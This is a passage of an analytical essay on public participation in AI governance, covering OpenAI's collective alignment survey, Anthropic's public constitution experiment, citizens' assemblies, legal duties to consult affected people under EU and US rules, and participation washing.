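An average can also hide a sharp disagreement. If four-fifths of the comparisons were about honesty and the rest about politics, people could agree with the Spec on 90% of the honesty comparisons and only 40% of the political ones, and overall agreement would still be 80%. The company chose the mix of prompts, so it influenced the average.

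OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the responses, had already learned from data on human preferences, and this probably affected how it read the Spec. The model might have agreed with participants nearly as often without seeing the Spec. Researchers could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec, or with a deliberately different one, and measuring how far agreement fell.

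Even if participants' rankings matched the rules perfectly, that would not mean they consented to the rules. Suppose one rule forbids all political messages aimed at an individual, and another forbids only false ones. If a user asks for a letter full of lies to turn a neighbour against the mayor, a refusal ranks first under both rules, so a participant who also ranks it first has not chosen between them. The rules lead to different rankings only when the user asks for a truthful letter, and participants can't express a view on that case unless somebody shows it to them.

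The range of responses people are asked to rank also matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that models' candidate answers are usually so alike that rankings of them miss important differences in people's values. It proposes generating answers that deliberately differ, and an open dataset built this way contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. OpenAI had also asked for varied opinions. But a ranking still shows only which response someone liked best, and a person who thinks a chatbot should stay out of politics may have to rank four political answers.

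### Who should have the last word?

OpenAI's reasons for keeping the final decision are fairly good. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and some risks appear only when millions of people use a system. The Spec has an example in which a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks ChatGPT to change his mind about a candidate. Someone ranking responses to that prompt might see a sincere voter who deserves a personal answer. But a campaign could send thousands of similar messages, each describing a different voter it wanted to manipulate. OpenAI therefore lets the model give general arguments for the other candidate but not tailor them to him.

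The company also had to consider whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and participants had not weighed erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) similarly says that people may not fully assess safety in a brief ranking exercise.

However, participants knew nothing about these trade-offs partly because of how OpenAI designed the exercise. It could have explained the risk of mass manipulation and asked them again. If they had changed their minds, the company would have had public support for its rule. Otherwise, it would at least have known it was overruling an informed opinion.

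OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to participants either, which it lists as a limitation of the work. Instead of asking people directly, it relied on a reasoning model to infer what their explanations implied. For a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants returned to rank new responses, and OpenAI could have shown the same people ten draft rules.

A company might still reject a rule that most participants had read and supported, but it would have to explain why. That is harder than explaining why it interpreted their rankings cautiously.

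### What happened in later rounds

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the model's behaviour. It reports that early results led directly to some changes, though the company did not consider the studies broadly representative.

The follow-up came in January 2026, when Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned the criteria from the August survey into a way of scoring chatbots. After cleaning, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They published a full set, in which criteria often conflict, and a core set with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In the full set, each criterion that a response meets adds this to its score, before the total is rescaled:

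contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

A criterion rated 8 by 16 people adds 16 points, which is 8 times the fourth root of 16. One that a participant thought of and rated 8 adds only 8, because nobody else rated it. OpenAI's ready-made criteria therefore tended to count for more than the participants' own ideas. Giving more weight to widely shared opinions is reasonable, but the ratings couldn't show how many people shared a participant's own idea, because nobody else saw it.

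The core set loses more of what participants asked for. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out men's power over women. The core set for this prompt asks for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but omits the request for Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants.

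To test the scores, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, so they are a better guide to the group's preferences than to any one member's, much like the demographic averages in studies of raters. The study measured how well five GPT-5 models fitted these preferences but did not report any change to the models or the Spec.

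The release notes list three more updates to the Spec since September 2025, made in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026. These deal mainly with mental health, teenagers and clearer instructions, and none of the entries mentions another round of public input. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment.

Ordinary complaints seem to work faster. According to OpenAI's release notes, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 "directly reflects user feedback" and made the model less likely to add needless caveats or hit dead ends. Less than two weeks later, another update cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". If OpenAI's account is accurate, public input changed the chatbot's behaviour. But this kind of input favours faults that annoy many customers, as the vendor's booking error did in the clinic example.

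### Anthropic's public constitution

The best evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour comes from a 2023 experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic trains its models with a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, the constitution. In the experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public write a constitution.

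About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement backed by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one backed by 95% and 40% scores only 0.38.

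This stops a large group from imposing its wishes on a small one. It also throws out any demand that only the small group makes, which could include protection from a harm the large group never experiences.

The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The researchers trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question positively where the other model would refuse.

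The comparison used two models trained in similar ways, so it is much better evidence that public input affects behaviour than a revised document would be. OpenAI published its account of the 2025 survey before the new wording took effect, so the account could not include such a comparison. But the researchers who ran the comparison had to turn loose public statements into instructions a model could learn from, and some of the difference between the models may come from how they did that. The model trained on the public's statements was an experiment and did not replace the product customers used.

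A small part of the public input reached customers. In 2024 Anthropic itself chose one principle from the experiment, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### Citizens' assemblies

Surveys and Polis votes give people little time to learn about a question or hear from those who disagree. A citizens' assembly is meant to give them that time. Its members, usually chosen by lottery within quotas, spend several days hearing evidence and discussing it before they make recommendations. An assembly could have considered the trade-offs that OpenAI said its participants had not weighed.

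In 2026 an assembly of 40 residents of Snohomish County, in Washington State, made 35 recommendations on AI. Their influence depends on how many the county adopts, pays for and carries out. A county can change how its own offices buy and use AI, but it can't rewrite the Model Spec. An assembly like this would therefore affect a chatbot's behaviour only indirectly, for example if the county refused to buy one that failed its residents' test.

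The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants local assemblies and global deliberation made part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By September it was still designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold assemblies, so most of its influence is still to come.

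The most ambitious proposal is a citizens' assembly on how fast the most powerful AI systems should advance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, calls for an assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the pace should ease, but Landemore and Tang argue that neither companies nor governments can slow down alone, because they fear a rival will keep going.

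They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to an AI company, racing is worth 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down while the rival races is worth 0. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which beats racing only if p is above 75%. So the company can choose to slow down without being forced, but only if it has good reason to trust its rival.

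Landemore and Tang think that trust requires inspections and a witness every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so those evaluators could do the inspections. But a rival government has little reason to rely on evaluators the companies bring in to apply risk limits the companies set. An independent assembly is supposed to be more credible.

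The argument depends heavily on those payoffs. If racing ahead of a rival that had slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the company believed, and no witness could change that. Governments also might not trust the assembly. If seats followed population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States, which might not reassure the US government. However, Landemore and Tang's proposal would let the public decide whether a company should build the next model yet, a question that no chatbot survey has included.

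### Learning from people's reports

All of these methods start with an organiser's question. Jessica Dai, a researcher who ran a small conference on public feedback for AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2026, wants evaluations to start from what people have experienced instead. In *Who is the public?* (2026), she argues that the public knows important things about living with AI that decision-makers seldom hear, and that evaluations can influence decisions because they gather scattered information into a form that people act on. Evaluations built from public feedback could therefore narrow the gap between those who control AI and everyone else.

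Counting complaints by group can provide evidence of a problem that no developer anticipated. Suppose the clinic's chatbot receives 100 complaints, and 12 come from Somali speakers, who make up 4% of patients. If complaints were spread evenly, about four would come from Somali speakers, and the probability of getting 12 or more by chance would be less than one in 1,000. The clinic would have a strong reason to test the chatbot's advice in Somali, even if each complaint on its own looked like a misunderstanding.

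But the calculation assumes that all patients are equally ready to complain. If Somali speakers complained three times as readily as others, the same 12 complaints would be no sign of worse advice. In this case, though, the clinic is more likely to miss a real problem than to see a false one, because complaints are much stronger evidence of a problem than a lack of complaints is of good service. Parents who never see the English answers may send in only two complaints, and a clinic that looked only at the reports would conclude that they were unusually well served.

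Dai concedes that the first premise glosses over who counts as the public. Dai's own study found that posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT could reveal something about the technology's wider effects, but ChatGPT users are a very specific part of the public. Records of real conversations show what people do with a chatbot, but not why they asked or what happened to them afterwards, and companies hold most of these records. Dai is cautiously optimistic about a new Anthropic programme that releases data to outside researchers.

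Recruiting people for a study gives researchers more control but creates a different bias. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is unclear how this affects who takes part. Opinion polls have similar problems, and Dai would trust them only for rough judgements, some of which are still useful. For example, polls presented at the conference showed that AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative, so a company that listened only to its own users would misjudge public opinion.

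## Must developers consult the people affected, and do they?

Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public about their chatbots voluntarily. Many laws and official guidelines on data and AI now mention consulting the people a system affects, but few require it. Whether an organisation must consult depends largely on whether the rule uses "shall", "may" or "could", and on the conditions attached.

### What the rules say

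| Rule | Whom it covers | Wording on consultation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 35(9) | Organisations planning risky uses of personal data | "Shall" seek people's views, where appropriate | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 and recital 96 | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | "Could involve" representatives, where appropriate | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
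| California's privacy rules | Businesses whose data use poses a significant privacy risk | "May involve" outside parties (2024 draft) | Final rules in effect since January 2026 |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Anyone who adopts it | Collect feedback from outside the team | Voluntary |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | US federal agencies | "Shall" consider more engagement | Rescinded in 2025 |
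| Washington and Colorado laws on facial recognition | Government agencies in those states | Must hold at least three community meetings | In force |

The GDPR comes closest to a general duty to consult. An organisation that plans a risky use of personal data has to assess the likely effects first, and under official guidelines it should record its reasons if it decides not to seek people's views. But the guidelines also suggest that a survey could be enough, which Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, call "wholly disappointing and inadequate". If the supermarket chain that scores video interviews operated in the EU, it would almost certainly have to do this assessment. It could email applicants a short questionnaire and still not learn about the software's errors, because few of those it rejected know that the software misheard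 them.

The AI Act's *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from public bodies, companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Amsterdam's welfare model would probably have needed one, but the supermarket's hiring software would not, even though the Act classes hiring as high-risk. The organisation must describe who might be harmed and how, but it doesn't have to consult them. Consultation appears only in *Recital 96* (European Commission), which explains the law but creates no duties. The European Parliament had proposed a duty to consult, with an exemption for small and medium-sized companies, but it was left out of the final text.

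The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the high-risk rules, also changed this assessment. Organisations can now reuse parts of their GDPR assessment, and the EU's AI Office has to write a template questionnaire to simplify the process. Neither change adds a duty to consult. In April 2025 the European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), had called stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments and asked for a public consultation on the questionnaire. The template could still help if it asked whom the organisation had consulted and what they objected to, because a regulator could then see if those questions had been left blank.

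American rules on consultation became weaker as officials revised them. An early draft of NIST's framework called for feedback from "external stakeholders". The final version calls for feedback from people "external to the team" that built or deployed the system, which could mean colleagues at the same company. In December 2023 California's privacy agency considered making businesses explain why they had consulted nobody outside the company. By November 2024 its draft said only that they "may" consult outsiders, and the final rules, which the state approved in September 2025, do not require it either.

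Federal agencies had firmer instructions for about a year. In March 2024, the White House budget office told them to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights. The office replaced that guidance in April 2025, and the new version refers instead to feedback from end users and the public.

The strongest duties to consult fall on governments. Washington and Colorado laws require an agency that wants to use facial recognition to invite public comment, hold meetings and consider what people say. Seattle's departments need the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology, and a seven-member advisory group assesses each request. At least five members must come from organisations that protect heavily watched communities. Even in these places, officials can go ahead despite the objections they hear. Kaminski and Malgieri know of no law that requires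 a company or agency to adopt what participants recommend.

### What the laws leave open

Kaminski and Malgieri compare the laws on six points: who counts as affected, who can represent them, how organisers should gather views, whether anyone pays for expertise, what the organisation must record, and whether people have a say over single systems or over general policy.

Most laws are vague about who counts as affected. Colorado's facial recognition law is an exception. It borrows a definition from environmental law, under which a neighbourhood counts as disproportionately affected if, for example, more than 40% of its households have low incomes or identify as minority. Defining affected people by neighbourhood works for street cameras, but it would not help a supermarket's job applicants with speech impairments, who live all over the country.

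Almost no law defines what it means to represent a community. Police advisory boards in San Francisco represent districts, while those in Phoenix represent demographic groups. Under the AI Act, the European Commission appoints an advisory forum from people with "recognised expertise" in AI. Charities may get some of those seats, but a person whose only relevant experience is losing benefits because of an algorithm probably won't.

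The largest gap is funding. Kaminski and Malgieri found no law that explicitly funds training or technical help for affected groups. In *Voices In, Voices Out*, Kaminski similarly finds that several laws do too little to provide the information and expertise that affected people would need.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill that never became law, had the most demanding record-keeping requirements. It would have made American companies document which recommendations they had used, which they had rejected, and why.

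Kaminski and Malgieri attribute this softness partly to politics. Community campaigners wanted participation because it would give people power, while regulators who preferred to let companies manage their own risks could accept it as another way to spot those risks. Both groups could support a clause about stakeholders as long as it said little about what happens when stakeholders object.

### Firmer duties, paid expertise and a group right

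Kaminski and Malgieri doubt that lawmakers are willing to make every company consult, so they offer proposals of different strengths. The strongest is a veto. A weaker proposal would make a company tell the regulator whenever it went ahead despite an objection, and enough objections would trigger closer supervision or a recall. The weakest is the rule California dropped, which would have required a company that consulted nobody to explain why. Kaminski and Malgieri expect less resistance to firm duties on regulators and public bodies, since these impose no costs on companies.

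Kaminski and Malgieri also want affected people to have money, information and access to neutral experts. They suggest public funding, perhaps from fines on large technology companies or a tax on risky systems, because people whom the company pays directly may hesitate to object.

Kaminski and Malgieri's most original proposal is a group right to contest. The GDPR already lets individuals contest some automated decisions about themselves. The new right would let a group challenge the system that makes those decisions. If enough people contested its decisions, the company would have to reassess the risks and perhaps redesign or withdraw the system. Alternatively, one representative could show that the system discriminates against a community, and the company would have to redo its decisions for everyone in that community.

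The complaint threshold matters a great deal for small groups. Suppose 50,000 people a year apply to the supermarket and 2% of them, or 1,000, have a speech impairment. If action requires complaints from 1% of all applicants, 500 people must complain, which equals half of those with an impairment. If the threshold is 1% of the affected group, ten complaints are enough. Kaminski and Malgieri add that regulators shouldn't treat an absence of complaints as approval, for the same reason that the clinic could learn nothing from a lack of complaints.

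They also worry that objections to one system never reach the people who write the rules for all AI systems. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave companies a legal defence if they followed NIST's framework. A company could consult a community, proceed despite its objections and still be in compliance, without the public or lawmakers ever learning of those objections.

Similarly, the EU will presume that systems meeting its official technical standards comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by the briefing's October 2026 update. Most of the standards are therefore still open to influence, and Kaminski and Malgieri report that a wider range of groups than usual has joined the bodies writing them.

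### The case against making consultation compulsory

Opponents of a duty to consult can object to its cost. A large company can absorb interpreters, fees and staff time much more easily than a start-up can, so the duty could protect companies that already dominate a market. Raposo thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding even without a duty to consult. According to the EU's 2026 regulation, compliance was more burdensome than expected, but because standards were late and national authorities were slow. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that costs could overwhelm smaller companies, but they give no figures for a typical consultation. Skipping consultation can also be expensive. Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on its welfare model, some of it after its Participation Council had said to stop.

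Consultation also causes delay, which is a particular problem for chatbots that change every few weeks. A law would have to say which changes are big enough to need a consultation. A low threshold would hold up urgent repairs, while a high one would let companies avoid consultation by splitting a large change into small ones.

A mandate to consult also creates work for the people it is meant to help. Suppose 2,000 employers in a country buy hiring software, and each must consult one of the ten charities that know about speech impairments. Each charity would get 200 requests a year. At eight hours per request, that is 1,600 hours of unpaid work, nearly a full-time job. Consulting once for the whole industry would make far more sense, which is partly why Kaminski and Malgieri want more participation in general policy.

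Well-funded groups have more reason to take a seat in the consultation once it carries legal weight. A patients' association that depends on one vendor's donations might object to a rival vendor's product, and it would be hard to tell whether the objection was sincere. A veto would increase the risk Kaminski and Malgieri warn about, that powerful groups could capture the process at the expense of more vulnerable ones.

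A legal duty to consult also encourages box-ticking, because it rewards organisations for proving that a meeting took place, and an attendance list is much easier to produce than a change of plan. Strict rules about how to consult could discourage organisations from trying better methods.

These objections are strong against a single rule for every AI system, but much weaker against a duty limited to public bodies, whose decisions people often can't avoid, or to systems used to decide who gets work, credit or benefits. A duty to give reasons for not consulting would also add little burden. Companies would soon learn to write bland reasons, but a regulator could compare them. If forty employers all said it was "impracticable" to speak to a disabled applicant, the regulator could ask them why.

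### What developers do

For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh analysed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations, including United Nations bodies, governments and campaign groups, but excluding companies. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision power, and 22 to foresee risks.

In a follow-up survey of 130 people who develop AI, about 32% expected their system to affect people who don't use it, but only 11% had involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. By contrast, 58% had involved typical users. Only 11% said they involved stakeholders to give agency to the people affected, while 48% did so to make the product easier to use.

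Consultation also tended to come too late for people to change much. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), and by that stage the system's purpose has usually been settled. When asked who decided how widely to involve people, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives, 35% the legal department and only 14% anyone responsible for ethics.

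Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from a site that pays people to take part in studies and the rest from the researchers' online networks, so the percentages are a rough guide to the industry. Kallina and colleagues also report that developers who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. That result deserves little weight because 11% of 130 is about 14 people and 4% is about five, and with numbers that small the survey could have missed a real difference.

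Ten of the respondents also gave long interviews. None had set a system's objectives together with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said managers or client companies set them, and three had used outside opinions to check whether those objectives were worth pursuing. Eight said what stakeholders wanted could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had warned of serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared about bad press. Interviewees' colleagues also sometimes wanted research to confirm what they had already decided. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about stakeholder involvement, so they were probably keener on it than most developers.

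The 28% in the survey who involved people to meet legal requirements ranked this, on average, as their second most important reason. This is a hopeful sign for supporters of regulation, since companies do seem to respond to the law. In the interviews, however, meeting legal requirements could mean asking a professional to approve the product, so a vague law may bring in more experts but nobody the system harms.

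Academic projects face less commercial pressure, but Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 of them and found a similar record of consulting the people affected. According to Kallina and colleagues, a second review, by Corbett and colleagues, placed recent academic projects on Arnstein's ladder and found much the same pattern.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory AI initiatives, 85 of which (65%) involved people in defining the problem. This seems to contradict Delgado and colleagues' earlier review, in which only 10% let participants shape a system's scope and purpose.

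The main reason is that Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, and left out projects that merely tested a product on users. The collection is therefore not evidence of how common participation is. But Mushkani classed 39 of the projects as community-led, which shows that communities can take part in big decisions.

Participation is less common in the technical work. Mushkani found it in governance in 72 projects and in evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in 9. This may be a sensible division of labour, because few people want to help choose a learning rate. But technical choices can involve moral ones, as when Amsterdam's developers chose which bias to correct.

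Half of the 131 projects are in North America or Europe. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so a project documented only on paper in Quechua, for example, would be very hard to find. Mushkani also flagged 24 entries as doubtful, many of them in policy and oversight, where participation is hard to tell from ordinary lobbying or debate.

### Participation washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues brought the charge of participation washing into debates about machine learning. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images, or who pick out traffic lights to prove they are human, do work that improves AI systems, often without credit. In consultation, the organiser gathers opinions briefly and on its own terms. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship in which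 designers share power. An organisation is participation washing when it advertises either of the first two kinds as the third.

Token consultation is worse than none in at least one respect, because it makes the developer harder to criticize. If the clinic's vendor never speaks to Somali-speaking parents, a journalist can report that. But if it invites four of them to a workshop after the product is finished, it can show the journalist a photograph of the workshop as evidence that it consulted them. The parents will have spent an afternoon there and will have less standing to complain.

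Still, a consultation can be honest even when participants have limited power. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) criticise washing but accept that legal accountability or technical oversight may limit what participants can decide in medicine or criminal justice. Arnstein's Denver residents changed the plan although they had no power to decide. The vendor would be honest if it told the parents that they could rewrite the fever advice but not withdraw the chatbot, and then used what they wrote.

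One possible remedy is for the organiser to publish, before a consultation starts, a list of the choices that are still open, who will make each one and when. People can then skip the consultation if only minor choices remain, such as the colour of a button. Organisers may dislike this because it commits them to keeping some choices open.

Another remedy is to publish what participants asked for, what the organisation rejected and why, as OpenAI did for two of its refusals. But the organisation writes this record, so it can summarise "withdraw this system" as "participants raised concerns about trust". Participants should therefore be able to correct the summary before publication or attach their own. Kaminski and Malgieri point out that companies often keep their risk assessments private, and propose that regulators pass the results on to affected groups.

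If participants can veto a system, there is little doubt that they have power. Ngozi Okidegbe, a legal scholar whom Kaminski and Malgieri cite, wants communities to be able to stop governments from using particular algorithms, with the deciding members chosen much as courts choose jurors. The case for a veto is strongest when governments use the algorithms, because people can't choose a different police force, for example. It is weaker for a product that people can decline, and weaker still when the people affected disagree. If some Somali-speaking parents want the chatbot switched off and others rely on it at night, a veto lets whichever side holds it decide for both.

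### How to tell whether participation changed anything

To show that participation worked, an organisation has to show that participants changed a decision and that the decision changed what happened to people. Organisations often show neither, and instead report how many people came and how satisfied they were.

To tell whether consultation changed a decision, someone has to know what the organisation would otherwise have done. Mushkani argues that a usable record must at least include the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. That is a good start, but it relies on public documents that the project's own team may have written.

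The supermarket could show its panel's influence more clearly by filing a dated plan with a regulator before the panel meets. If the plan includes scoring fluency, the panel objects, and the final software ignores fluency, the panel very probably caused the change. The supermarket might cheat by filing a deliberately bad plan so that it can later make concessions. Changes that cost the supermarket money are therefore more convincing evidence than changes it already had reason to want.

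The second part needs a comparison, because other things change at the same time. Suppose 5% of applicants with speech impairments reached a human interviewer before the panel met, and 12% did afterwards. The vendor may have improved its speech recognition in the same month. To separate the two effects, the chain could apply the panel's change to a random half of its applicants for a year. If 12% of the 500 people with impairments in that half reach an interviewer, and 8% of the 500 in the other half do, the panel's change accounts for about four of the seven points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3 or 4 times in 100.

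Such a trial would leave half the applicants with a worse system for a year, so it is hard to justify once the fault is beyond doubt. In that case, the chain could replay old recordings through both versions without harming anyone, if the applicants gave permission.

Lasting effects are even harder to show. Mushkani found an end date for only 29 of the 131 projects, and a project marked as active may have ended without anyone updating its website. A vendor can also accidentally undo a fix when it releases a new model, so the supermarket would have to repeat its test after every update.
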